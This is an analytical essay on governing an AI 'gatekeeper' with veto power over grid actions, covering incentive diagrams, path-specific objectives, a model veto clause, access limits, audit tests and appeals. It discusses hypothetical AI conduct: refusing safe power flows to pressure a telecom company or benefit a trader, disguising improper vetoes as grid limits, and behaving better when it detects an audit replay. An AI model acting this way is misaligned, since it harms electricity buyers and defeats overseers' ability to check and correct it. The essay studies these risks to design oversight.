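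*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the distinction with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer might take account of how many graduate students are in the class but can't change that number. Putting the lecture online does change attendance, which affects test results. The lecturer therefore has an incentive to respond to the number of graduate students and to control attendance.

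Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, detect such incentives with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, for its utility (the score it tries to maximise) and for other variables, with arrows showing what affects what. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the backup link, the arrows form these chains:

- Link tonight → decision to approve or refuse
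- Link tonight → safe flow tonight → score
- Decision → flow tonight → score
- Decision → complaints → repair → link tomorrow → flow tomorrow → score

A variable has value of information if knowing it before deciding could improve the score. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision in some case when the variable changes. Both can apply to the state of the link tonight, because it determines which flows are safe.

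An instrumental control incentive is possible only if a path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. No path runs from the decision to the state of the link tonight, so the gatekeeper can't gain by influencing it. A path does run through the state of the link tomorrow, because a refusal may bring the repair forward.

Suppose engineers score the gatekeeper on how much power crosses the line safely over three evenings, to discourage it from refusing everything. The link works tonight but will be down for the next two evenings unless the telecom company does maintenance early, which it will do only if a refusal tonight leads to complaints. If the gatekeeper approves 900 MW tonight, the flows are 900, 600 and 600 MW, a total of 2,100. If it refuses, they are 600, 900 and 900 MW, a total of 2,400, so the best policy under this score is to refuse a safe flow.

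Everitt and colleagues test for a control incentive by asking whether the score under the best policy would change if a variable took the value it would have had after a different decision. Here the best policy is to refuse, which scores 2,400. If the link still failed on the later evenings, as it would after an approval, the score would be 1,800. The gatekeeper therefore has an incentive to control the repair.

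#### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring an agent only on effects that don't pass through certain variables. The paper calls these variables delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify what the agent should want for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. One example is a market price, because influencing it on purpose may be illegal. Another is a system with deliberately separated roles, such as one where a judge has to apply the law without considering the political consequences. Telecom maintenance fits the second example, since society has given it to somebody other than the grid operator.

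Engineers calculate a path-specific objective by replacing the delicate variable with the value it would have had under a default decision. If the default is approval, the calculation treats the link as down on the later evenings, whatever the gatekeeper does. Approving then scores 900 + 600 + 600 = 2,100, and refusing scores 600 + 600 + 600 = 1,800. If the default is refusal, approving scores 2,700 and refusing scores 2,400. Approving scores 300 more in both cases, which is the difference it makes to tonight's flow.

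The agent can still respond if the delicate variable changes for other reasons. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' simulations, an agent could take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person blocked the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective took the long path, but it used the short one if the person had ended up in the river by accident. Likewise, a gatekeeper could approve more power after an early repair, even though it hadn't refused any requests in order to cause that repair.

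Two related methods also remove the incentive. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to consider only the immediate results of each action, while an overseer's approval accounts for the long term. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states. A gatekeeper trained this way would ignore tomorrow's link, so people would have to watch for slow harms. *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, in which an agent prepares for an event but assumes that it can't influence the event's probability. Such a gatekeeper could plan for the link to be working or broken tomorrow while assuming that its refusals don't affect which happens.

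#### What it does to the four vetoes

V1 passes because it depends on the link tonight. V3 fails if the regulator marks South's price as delicate, because the refusal helps the firm only by raising that price.

V2 is less obvious, because a higher price could help even a gatekeeper whose only objective is to prevent shortages, by leading the £60 plants to run. If the price is delicate, the gatekeeper is not allowed to count on that reaction. It can still refuse a schedule if another would prevent the shortage without that reaction, for example because the other schedule includes a promise of 100 MW.

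Marking phone service as delicate would also rule out V4. The gatekeeper would no longer try to keep the exchange running, so it would approve the repairs and cut off the town's phones as a side effect.

#### Criticism

Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if unintended effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be harmful. They call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but preferences changed somewhat even when the system made random recommendations.

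*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition of influence because control incentives leave out accidental side effects. The broader definition suits the telecom company's position better because the company gets the same complaints after a refusal whether or not the gatekeeper had anything to gain from them.

The same gap limits what the diagrams could prove to a regulator. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that its formal definition of intention requires the same kind of path as a control incentive. A correct diagram with no such path is therefore evidence that the gatekeeper isn't trying to influence repairs. But European merger law considers both the aim and the effect of a public authority's powers, and the diagram doesn't show how large the effect is.

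The diagram also has to be correct. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis describes the incentives in a given causal graph. If the engineers leave out the arrow from complaints to repairs, the diagram won't show an incentive that still exists in the grid. Everitt and colleagues add that diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is and don't handle relationships that change over time well. Their analysis also has only one decision-maker, but a telecom company might make its own decision to delay a repair in the hope of being paid for it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the approach to several agents, but an engineer would then also need to model what the company wants.

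### Limit by referral

When the only harm is in a neighbour's domain, the gatekeeper may refuse only if that neighbour's authority wants it to. The authority can decide the particular case or set a binding constraint in advance.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a contract under which a high-risk AI agent can act, stop, escalate (ask a human authority), or defer (hold a safe state). Each approval covers only the versions of the rules and evidence that the reviewer saw. The proposal sets out the minimum contents of a policy, and nobody has deployed it.

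Asking the relevant authority in each case works for V4 if somebody answers quickly, because the repairs can probably wait half an hour while the gatekeeper contacts the telecom authority. Waiting is less acceptable in V3, because holding the flow at 600 MW for half an hour while the market regulator considers the firm's problems would cost South's buyers £45,000. The gatekeeper should therefore wait only when the action is planned work that can be postponed and somebody's life may be at risk.

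The telecom authority could avoid most of the delay by listing protected customers in advance, with the longest time each may go without grid power. If the list gives the mobile exchange a limit of four hours, the gatekeeper blocks the six-hour repair unless the grid operator supplies a generator. The telecom authority, not the gatekeeper, still decides how important the phone service is, and it is better placed to know whether another network covers the town.

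The list must be short enough to leave the grid operator some choice in an emergency. Suppose South is 300 MW short and has to disconnect customers. If protected customers account for 1,300 MW of its 1,500 MW demand, the operator can disconnect only 200 MW from unprotected customers. The telecom authority has little reason to keep its list short, because the burden falls on the grid operator and other customers. The regulator could cap the lists for phones, hospitals and gas sites at a combined 1,200 MW, so that adding one customer might mean removing another.

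An incomplete list can also do harm, as it did in the Texas crisis when unprotected gas sites lost power. Authorities should therefore review the lists with the grid operator before an emergency.

### When a market concern becomes a grid risk

Somebody could get around the limit by reason if they described a market harm as a distant grid harm. In V3, they might argue that the firm's bankruptcy would frighten investors, a plant in South would close, and the region would run short of power some years later. A shortage is a grid harm, so V3 would then appear to pass.

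Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI makes this argument easier to make, because it sets no time limit on the future effects that a world model must include, and almost any market event might eventually affect the power supply.

A probability threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bankruptcy has a 10% chance of frightening investors, which would have a 20% chance of closing a plant, which would have a 5% chance of causing a shortage. The chance of a shortage is

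0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

That is ten times the 1 in 10,000 in Dalrymple's example specification. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and anyone who wants the refusal can choose numbers that exceed the threshold.

A time limit works better. If the gatekeeper may consider only harms within the next six hours, a plant closure several years away can't justify a refusal. The limit must still be long enough to cover the proposed schedule. With a one-hour limit, the gatekeeper would have to ignore the shortage in V2, which comes later in the evening.

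Some real dangers develop more slowly. Running a plant hard on Monday could use up fuel that South needs on Friday, and a six-hour limit would exclude that shortage. Human planners can deal with it because they have time to buy fuel, postpone maintenance or ask the regulator for a new rule. A gatekeeper's veto is most valuable when nobody has time for these steps.

The third safeguard is the burden of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to show that those systems are safe. That requirement is reasonable for the physical safety of a proposed flow, but not if the controller also has to prove that no bankruptcy could ever cause a blackout, because it could never rule out every way that might happen.

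The burden of proof should therefore depend on the kind of risk. The controller should have to show that its action is safe under a published list of neighbouring conditions, such as the state of the backup link. Anyone who wants the gatekeeper to consider something else should have to show how it would physically harm the grid within the time limit, and by how many megawatts or volts. For V3, they would need evidence that a plant was about to stop running, and the firm owns no plants on the small grid.

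Worst-case assumptions need the same limits, because overly cautious ones would also let the gatekeeper find a shortage every time it checked. The published list should give the range of values the gatekeeper may assume for each condition and the evidence for that range.

Even a valid proof depends on the facts it starts from. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs submitted with an AI agent's requests, and it treats compliance with the contract separately from safety in the world. If a faulty signal reports that the backup link is working, a controller can correctly prove that 900 MW complies with the rules even though the line is unsafe.

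### A model clause

The limit by reason deals with V1, V2 and V3, and referral repairs its verdict on V4. Limits on necessity, incentives and effects reduce the harm that even a justified veto can do. A clause that combines them could read:

1. **Grounds.** The gatekeeper may refuse an action only if the action would create a probability greater than p of a harm in list M within T hours, and refusing would reduce that probability.
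2. **Evidence.** The gatekeeper may base this finding on the grid's condition and on the neighbouring conditions in register N, within the ranges given there. A change in price, a company's losses or a loss of phone service is not itself a harm in list M.
3. **Burden of proof.** The proposer must show that the action is safe under the conditions in register N. Anyone who wants to add a condition must show how it could physically cause a harm in list M within T hours.
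4. **Alternatives.** With each refusal, the gatekeeper must state the closest action that it would approve, as measured by C. The grid operator must look for a less restrictive safe action whenever there is time.
5. **Protected customers.** The gatekeeper must refuse to disconnect a customer on list P for longer than the list allows, unless the disconnection is necessary to prevent a harm in list M. The customers on the list may use no more than Q megawatts in total.
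6. **Incentives.** Nobody may train or reward the gatekeeper for effects that its refusals have through the variables in list V.
7. **Repeated refusals.** If refusals based on the same neighbouring condition exceed K hours in a year, the grid operator must offer to pay for a remedy that costs less than further refusals. The gatekeeper must continue to refuse unsafe actions in the meantime.

For the small grid, the parameters might be:

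| Parameter | Meaning | Possible value | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Grid harms | Overloads and power shortages | Grid regulator |
| p | Highest acceptable probability of harm | 1 in 10,000 per six-hour schedule | Grid regulator |
| T | How far ahead the gatekeeper may look | 6 hours | Grid regulator |
| N | Neighbouring conditions it may use | State of the backup link, price forecast, plants' promises | Grid, market and telecom regulators |
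| C | Measure of restriction | Megawatts of change from the proposal | Grid, market and telecom regulators |
| P | Protected customers and their time limits | Mobile exchange, 4 hours | Telecom authority, with others for hospitals and gas |
| Q | Most power that protected customers may use | 1,200 MW | Grid regulator |
| V | Variables it may not gain from influencing | South's price, telecom repairs | Market and telecom regulators |
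| K | Hours of refusals before the operator must offer a remedy | 3 hours | Grid and telecom regulators |

These values are illustrations, and some are generous. With four six-hour schedules a day, a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each would allow about one harmful event every seven years. A regulator that found this too frequent could lower p, but the gatekeeper would then refuse more schedules, which would raise costs for South's buyers.

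Under the exception in clause 5, the exchange in V4 could still lose power during a severe shortage. If the grid operator has to disconnect 300 MW to prevent a wider blackout, protecting every customer on the list could leave them all without power. The telecom authority should know this when it draws up the list, so that it can require larger batteries at the exchanges where a failure would cut off emergency calls.

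## Enforcing the rule through access limits, audits and appeals

A gatekeeper could break a rule like the model clause because of a software error, a badly chosen setting or an unchecked update. Hardware and passwords can enforce part of the rule by stopping the gatekeeper from sending commands to a telecom network or a market. Enforcing the rest depends on records that an auditor can check and people who can overturn the gatekeeper's refusals.

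### Separating the power to read from the power to act

Control rooms run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies from seven countries as voluntary guidance on adding AI to these systems. The guidance recommends pushing data out of the control network for AI to use, without giving the AI lasting access to that network. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved.

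A gatekeeper can't follow that advice completely. It has to sit in the path of grid commands to stop them, and it needs incoming telecom data. The operator can still limit each connection to the access its purpose requires.

The strongest measure is a data diode, which is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical cable with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. If the telecom company reports the state of the backup link through a diode, even a hacked gatekeeper can't send anything back that way. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, warns that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. A false report that the link is down would still get through.

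This diode protects the telecom company, but it brings outside data into the grid's control network. Keeping the messages simple reduces the risk. The gatekeeper needs only the link's status, so each message can contain just the time and one of two permitted values, and the receiving equipment can reject anything else. The operator can also send its own test messages over the backup link and compare the results with the company's reports. Since the gatekeeper can't request a lost report, the company should send a new one every few seconds.

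A read-only feed is cheaper but gives a weaker guarantee, because the connection may run both ways and the feed relies on software permissions to stop the gatekeeper from changing anything. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes setting read and write permissions for individual data points, so a gatekeeper could read a power plant's output without being able to change its target. But somebody can set permissions wrongly, and the same guidance notes that most operational technology networks have neither authentication nor encryption. On such a network, equipment may accept commands from any device that can reach it.

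Read-only access also doesn't control what happens to the data afterwards. CISA warns that if operators train a model on measurements, the model may retain them in statistical form. A later version of the gatekeeper could therefore pass telecom data to a trading desk, even under a ban like FERC's No-Conduit Rule.

The gatekeeper can use one account to read data and another to block commands, so that a thief who steals the reading account can't block anything. Digital signatures can restrict the gatekeeper further. The AI controller signs every command, the gatekeeper adds its own signature to those it approves, and equipment obeys only commands with both signatures. A gatekeeper without the controller's key can then block a command but can't write or alter one. Old equipment often can't check signatures, so a secure gateway in front of it would have to check them.

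| Measure | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link from the telecom company | The gatekeeper can't send anything back through the link | False status reports |
| Read-only feed | The gatekeeper can't change the source, if the permissions are right | Wrong permissions, later misuse of the data |
| Separate credentials | The reading account can't block or issue commands | Theft of both accounts |
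| Two signatures on each command | The gatekeeper can't create or alter a command | Refusals for improper reasons |

None of these measures would stop V1 or V4, or a gatekeeper that refuses 900 MW every evening until the telecom company hires a particular contractor.

Withholding the trading firm's accounts from an AI gatekeeper would prevent V3. Telling the gatekeeper to ignore the accounts is less reliable, because "prompts are not enforceable constraints" (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026, *Assured Autonomy*).

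### What each veto should record

Because access limits can't separate proper refusals from improper ones, the gatekeeper has to leave evidence each time it refuses. For V1, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example for V1 |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Raise the flow from 600 MW to 900 MW at 18:00 |
| Grid limit at risk | 600 MW on the line between North and South |
| Neighbouring condition relied on | Backup link down, with no test message since 17:42 |
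| Alternatives rejected | 900 MW with some £120 plants already running, because nobody could lower the flow in time |
| Closest action it would approve | 600 MW |
| Expiry | 18:15, or sooner if the link works for five minutes |
| Versions | World model, settings and software in use |

The expiry time keeps a refusal from outlasting its cause, the way ERCOT's $9,000 price outlasted the load shedding in Texas. If V1 expires at 18:15, the controller can then propose 900 MW again, and the gatekeeper has to recheck the link before it refuses.

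An appeal body can examine the entry on alternatives. In this case, the entry depends on the claim that nobody could have lowered the flow in time, and engineers can check that claim against how quickly the plants and the line respond.

The operator shouldn't be able to rewrite a record after a complaint. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs and versioned policies among the requirements for accountability. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each record a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The operator should also send copies to a regulator, because anyone who controls the only copy could change a record and recalculate all the later fingerprints.

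The operator also needs to keep the records long enough for an auditor to compare them with market data. EU Regulation 2019/943 (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires large generating companies to keep hourly data on each plant for five years so that authorities can check their dispatch decisions and bids. If the operator kept veto records for the same period, an auditor could see who gained from each refusal.

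A complete record can still contain a false reason. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that offer testable evidence from stories that only justify a decision afterwards. The record for V1 is testable because it includes a limit and a condition that someone else can check.

### Recomputing the limit

The recomputation test checks whether the grid was really at risk:

1. The auditor takes the proposed action and the state of the grid from the record.
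2. The auditor confirms the neighbouring condition from a source outside the gatekeeper's control, such as the telecom company's fault log.
3. A separate team enters these facts into its own model of the grid, without seeing the gatekeeper's answer.
4. The team calculates the limit and decides whether the proposed action was safe.
5. The auditor compares the results, using a tolerance chosen in advance.
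6. If the limits differ by more than the tolerance, or the separate model would have approved the action, the veto goes to investigation.

With a tolerance of 2%, a recomputed limit of 610 MW would confirm V1. If the gatekeeper had disguised V3 as a line problem, the separate model would calculate a limit of 900 MW, which would reveal the disguise.

EU law already gives regulators much of what they need for this test. Under Regulation 2019/943, grid operators must publish their general method for calculating transfer capacity, and regulators must approve it. Operators must also give regulators their network data on request, and the regulators and any consultants they hire must keep it confidential.

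### Replaying the case with different winners

Recomputing a decision can't catch a gatekeeper that uses a genuine doubt as an excuse. Suppose the backup link has lost one message and been silent for four minutes. If the rules let the gatekeeper act after either one lost message or ten minutes of silence, it could defend a limit of either 600 MW or 900 MW, so the separate team could confirm a refusal based on the lower limit. But the gatekeeper might be choosing the lower limit only on evenings when a refusal helps the trading firm.

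The replay test looks for this:

1. The auditor loads the version of the gatekeeper that made the decision and restores all its inputs.
2. The auditor keeps everything that affects grid risk fixed, including the line, demand, the plants' expected output and the messages from the link.
3. The auditor changes only what the neighbour would gain or lose. For example, the trading firm now profits from low prices in South.
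4. The gatekeeper decides again.
5. If the verdict changes, the veto goes to investigation.

The auditor should also reverse other interests, such as who owns the £60 plants and who receives the congestion income. In V4, the auditor could change how much the telecom company earns from the mobile exchange while keeping the exchange on the list of protected customers. The gatekeeper may refuse because the exchange is on the list, but the company's revenue should not affect the decision.

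V2 is harder to replay because the price forecast shows who will gain and also helps to predict whether the £60 plants will run. If the auditor changed the price and let the gatekeeper recalculate the plants' output, the grid risk would change too, so a different verdict would not prove that the gatekeeper had considered who gains.

Designers can solve this by splitting the software into two programs. The first uses prices to forecast the plants' output in megawatts, and the second makes the decision using only that forecast. The auditor can then hold the forecast fixed and change the price, though the forecasting program needs its own audit in case its errors consistently favour someone.

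Some AI systems also give different answers to identical inputs. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into large language models. If the gatekeeper contains such a model, the auditor has to run each version of the case many times. If the gatekeeper refused 48 times out of 50 when the firm gains and 30 out of 50 when it loses, that would be strong evidence that the firm's position affects its decisions. Dai and colleagues prefer deterministic systems for safety-critical work partly because people can replay them.

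### Auditing a year of vetoes

Suppose a gatekeeper issues 1,000 vetoes in a year. The auditor replays each case with every telecom link set to "working" to find the vetoes that depend on telecom data. In 140 cases, the gatekeeper no longer issues a veto.

Recomputation confirms 120 of these 140, and the other 20 go to investigation. That is 14%, but it doesn't mean that the gatekeeper abused its power 20 times. Investigators might find the following:

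| Finding | Vetoes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A repair report arrived late, so the link was already working | 11 | Make the telecom company report more often |
| One of the two models had an old rating for the line | 6 | Correct the rating and repeat the test |
| Nothing in the record explains the difference | 3 | Treat as a breach unless the operator can explain it |

The 120 confirmed vetoes still need the replay test, because recomputation would also confirm a borderline veto that the gatekeeper made for the wrong reason. If the gatekeeper is deterministic, even one changed verdict would be serious, because it would show that a forbidden consideration can decide a case.

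The remaining 860 vetoes don't depend on telecom data, and checking them all may cost too much. The auditor could draw 300 at random and put them through both tests. If none is faulty, the true share of faulty vetoes could still be above zero. If that share is p, the chance of finding no faults in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

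p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing three by the sample size gives a rough upper bound on the share of faulty vetoes. For a sample of 300, that is 1%, or about eight of the 860 vetoes. This approximation is for samples drawn from an unlimited supply. Because the auditor has checked over a third of the vetoes, an exact calculation lowers the bound to six.

A 1% bound on the error rate is less reassuring for approvals. If this gatekeeper checked an action every five minutes, it approved about 104,000 that year. A faultless sample of 300 approvals would be consistent with roughly 1,000 mistaken ones. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faultless cases.

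These bounds hold only if the sample is random. The auditor should therefore choose the cases, and the operator shouldn't know in advance which ones.

### What both tests can miss

Two models can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose each is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04% of cases. But if the same outdated file of line ratings causes three-quarters of each model's errors, both will be wrong in at least 1.5% of cases.

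Regulators risk this problem when they build their model from the grid operator's data. In the Iberian blackout, for example, two models that relied on power plants' official settings would have had the same error. The separate team should therefore measure some inputs itself, such as the real settings at a sample of plants.

The tests are also applied to one veto at a time, so they can miss effects that build up. Suppose the 120 confirmed vetoes all concerned the same backup link and lasted two hours each. At £18,000 an hour, they would have added £4.3 million to the cost of producing power, when a permanent repair cost £50,000. Each veto would have passed both tests, so an auditor has to add up the hours and costs for each neighbour to notice the total.

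An improper motive can also influence the settings. If a grid operator that keeps the congestion income sets the gatekeeper to treat the link as down after one lost message, the gatekeeper will apply that rule to everyone. Recomputing the verdict won't reveal the problem, because it will use the same rule and give the same result. The auditor should therefore examine who changed each setting, when, and what the operator stood to gain.

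Neither test covers actions that the controller never proposed because it had learned the gatekeeper would refuse them. A sophisticated gatekeeper might also detect that a replay is artificial and behave better during it, so auditors should use realistic values and keep the replays out of any training data.

### Who can overturn a refusal

Most audits come too late to help with tonight's power supply. The people who can act on a refusal need different powers depending on how much time they have:

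| Time available | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes | The engineer on duty in the control room | Let one action through |
| Days | An appeal panel independent of the grid operator | Correct facts and settings, order compensation |
| A year | The grid, market and telecom regulators | Change the rule or withdraw powers |

Nobody can study a power-flow calculation in seconds, so the operator should prepare a list of emergency actions that skip the gatekeeper, such as disconnecting customers when frequency is falling. At one point in the Texas crisis, ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to act. They would not have had time to contest a software decision about which circuits to spare.

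In a few minutes, the engineer on duty can judge whether the gatekeeper has made a simple factual mistake. If the gatekeeper reports that the backup link is down but test messages are getting through, the engineer can allow 900 MW. CISA calls emergency access to OT "non-negotiable" and suggests emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a strict audit trail. An override should likewise cover one action, expire when that action ends and require a written reason soon afterwards.

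Market and telecom staff shouldn't have this authority. A trader has a reason to restore a flow of cheap power, and a telecom manager may know that the link works but not whether the line is safe. They can report facts to the control room and leave the decision to the engineer.

Overrides can also undermine the rule. If the engineer approves 900 MW every time South's buyers complain, the gatekeeper no longer protects the line, so auditors should recompute overrides as well as vetoes. An engineer who never disagrees with the software is also a problem. CISA warns that people who rely too much on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Regular practice with the gatekeeper switched off would help preserve those skills and test the fallback.

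### Appeals and the objection that they are too slow

A telecom company, a power plant or a group of electricity buyers should be able to appeal even though the gatekeeper never gave them an instruction. The appeals panel needs experts on the grid and the appellant's sector, and access to the full record. It could give the appellant a version of the record without confidential data.

Grid engineers can reasonably object that an appeal to a panel is too slow. If the gatekeeper refuses to send South 900 MW at 18:00 on Monday, that affects the evening peak, and a decision on Friday comes too late to change it. If the grid had to wait for the panel before acting on a refusal, the delay could cause the overload that the refusal was meant to prevent.

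The objection shows that an appeal shouldn't suspend a refusal, but many refusals come from a setting or fault that will persist the next day. If a wrong setting blocks 900 MW for two hours every evening, South's buyers lose £180,000 a day. Deciding the appeal within five days limits the loss to £900,000, compared with £16.2 million if the decision takes 90 days.

An appeal can't repair some one-off harms. If a mobile exchange is wrongly refused reconnection and its batteries run out, compensation can cover the lost revenue but can't make up for emergency calls that people were unable to make. The telecom authority therefore has to settle such cases beforehand, through the list of protected customers, and the engineer on duty has to be able to correct mistakes during the outage.

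### How Europe's regional centres handle refusals

European grid operators can already refuse certain instructions on safety grounds, subject to later review. Regional Coordination Centres calculate cross-border capacity and check security across several operators' grids. Under Regulation 2019/943, they issue "coordinated actions" on both, and operators must carry them out unless doing so would breach their operational security limits.

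An operator that declines must give detailed reasons to the centre and the region's other operators without undue delay. The centre then assesses how the refusal affects those operators and may propose a different set of actions. On other subjects, such as outage planning, the centre normally issues only recommendations, and an operator that departs from one must justify its decision.

The centres' predecessors had less power. A recital to an earlier regulation, also on EUR-Lex, let each grid operator decide whether to follow the predecessors' recommendations and kept it responsible for security in its own area. The EU has since made some of the centres' decisions binding but left the safety exception to the grid operators.

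Any grid operator in the region can ask for a review of the centre's action, and the centre then confirms or changes it. The request doesn't suspend the action unless the action would breach an operator's security limits. A gatekeeper's appeals could follow the same principle, with the safer option applying until the panel decides. For V1, that would keep the flow at 600 MW.

The arrangement has weaknesses that a gatekeeper shouldn't copy. Each operator defines the security limits it uses to justify refusing an action, and the refusal procedure doesn't require an outsider to recompute them. The centre also reviews its own decisions. Only grid operators can request a review, so a power trader or telecom company that lost money would have to seek a remedy elsewhere.

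### When energy and telecom regulators disagree

An appeal can also reveal a conflict between two regulators that are both doing their jobs. Suppose the backup link needs the £50,000 repair. The telecom regulator may refuse to let phone customers pay for a repair that mainly benefits electricity buyers. The energy regulator may refuse to let the grid operator add another company's repair costs to electricity bills. If both refuse, the link stays broken and the gatekeeper correctly refuses 900 MW every evening.

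Regulators can avoid this by agreeing on who pays before the gatekeeper starts work. The energy regulator could allow the grid operator to recover its share whenever paying would cost less than further refusals. The telecom regulator could require the company to accept such an offer or explain why it can't.

They also need to agree on who decides which facts. The telecom regulator could settle questions about phone service, such as how long an exchange can run on batteries, and the energy regulator could settle whether a line is overloaded. If each accepts the other's findings, the remaining dispute is about priorities, such as whether six hours of repairs should wait for a generator. A government or legislature should name somebody to settle such disputes, because neither regulator has authority over both sectors.

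Some countries have a single regulator for electricity and telecoms, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency, whereas Britain divides them between Ofgem and Ofcom. A single agency can settle disputes between the two sectors internally, which is simpler, but outsiders may find it harder to see which sector it favored. It should therefore publish its reasons.

Such disputes can take a long time. ACER did not settle the one over Sweden's exception until October 2022, even though every regulator involved was applying the same energy law. ACER has no power to settle a dispute between an energy regulator and a telecom regulator.

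### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A grid gatekeeper would probably qualify, because its purpose is to prevent dangerous actions. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

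From then on, the provider that develops such a system will have to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and build in automatic logging. The system must meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The organisation that uses it must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it, who must be able to disregard its output or stop it.

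These duties support the measures above but don't replace them. The Act requires logs but doesn't require each refusal to name a grid limit and an expiry time. A gatekeeper could meet the accuracy standard and still pressure a telecom company through correct refusals. Six months of logs would also cover only half the period of an annual review.

The Act is weaker still on outside checks and appeals. The provider of an AI safety component for electricity can normally assess its own compliance, without review by an independent body. The Act gives people affected by decisions based on some other kinds of high-risk AI a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure. A telecom company could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but any right to reasons for a particular veto would have to come from elsewhere, such as the grid operator's licence.

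The technical standards may not fit a control room either. CISA found in December 2025 that international AI standards mainly concerned ordinary IT. It also called it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT.

### Reviewing the rule each year

The annual review should look for patterns that no single appeal would reveal. The grid, market and telecom regulators need the total hours of refusals linked to each neighbouring condition, the cost to each group, the results of both audit tests and every change to the settings. They also need to know how often engineers overrode the gatekeeper and how many appeals succeeded.

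The reporting rules for Regional Coordination Centres are a model for part of this enforcement. The centres must monitor which coordinated actions and recommendations they issued, how far grid operators followed them and what resulted. They report this every year to regulators and ACER, and publish the reports without sensitive information. A gatekeeper's operator could likewise publish totals without revealing the state of individual telecom links.

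Regulators need to agree on the consequences of the review before they see the results. In a conceptual paper without field trials, Dai and colleagues argue that an AI system should gain autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person in charge. For example, a rule might remove the gatekeeper's power to decide how a telecom fault changes a limit if more than 10% of telecom-based vetoes fail recomputation. Human operators would then set those limits until the grid operator had fixed the cause.

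In the hypothetical year, 14% failed, so the gatekeeper would lose that power. If late repair reports caused 11 of the 20 failures, the telecom company could fix most of the problem by reporting more often. The grid operator would still have to explain the three vetoes nobody could account for before the regulators gave the gatekeeper that power back.
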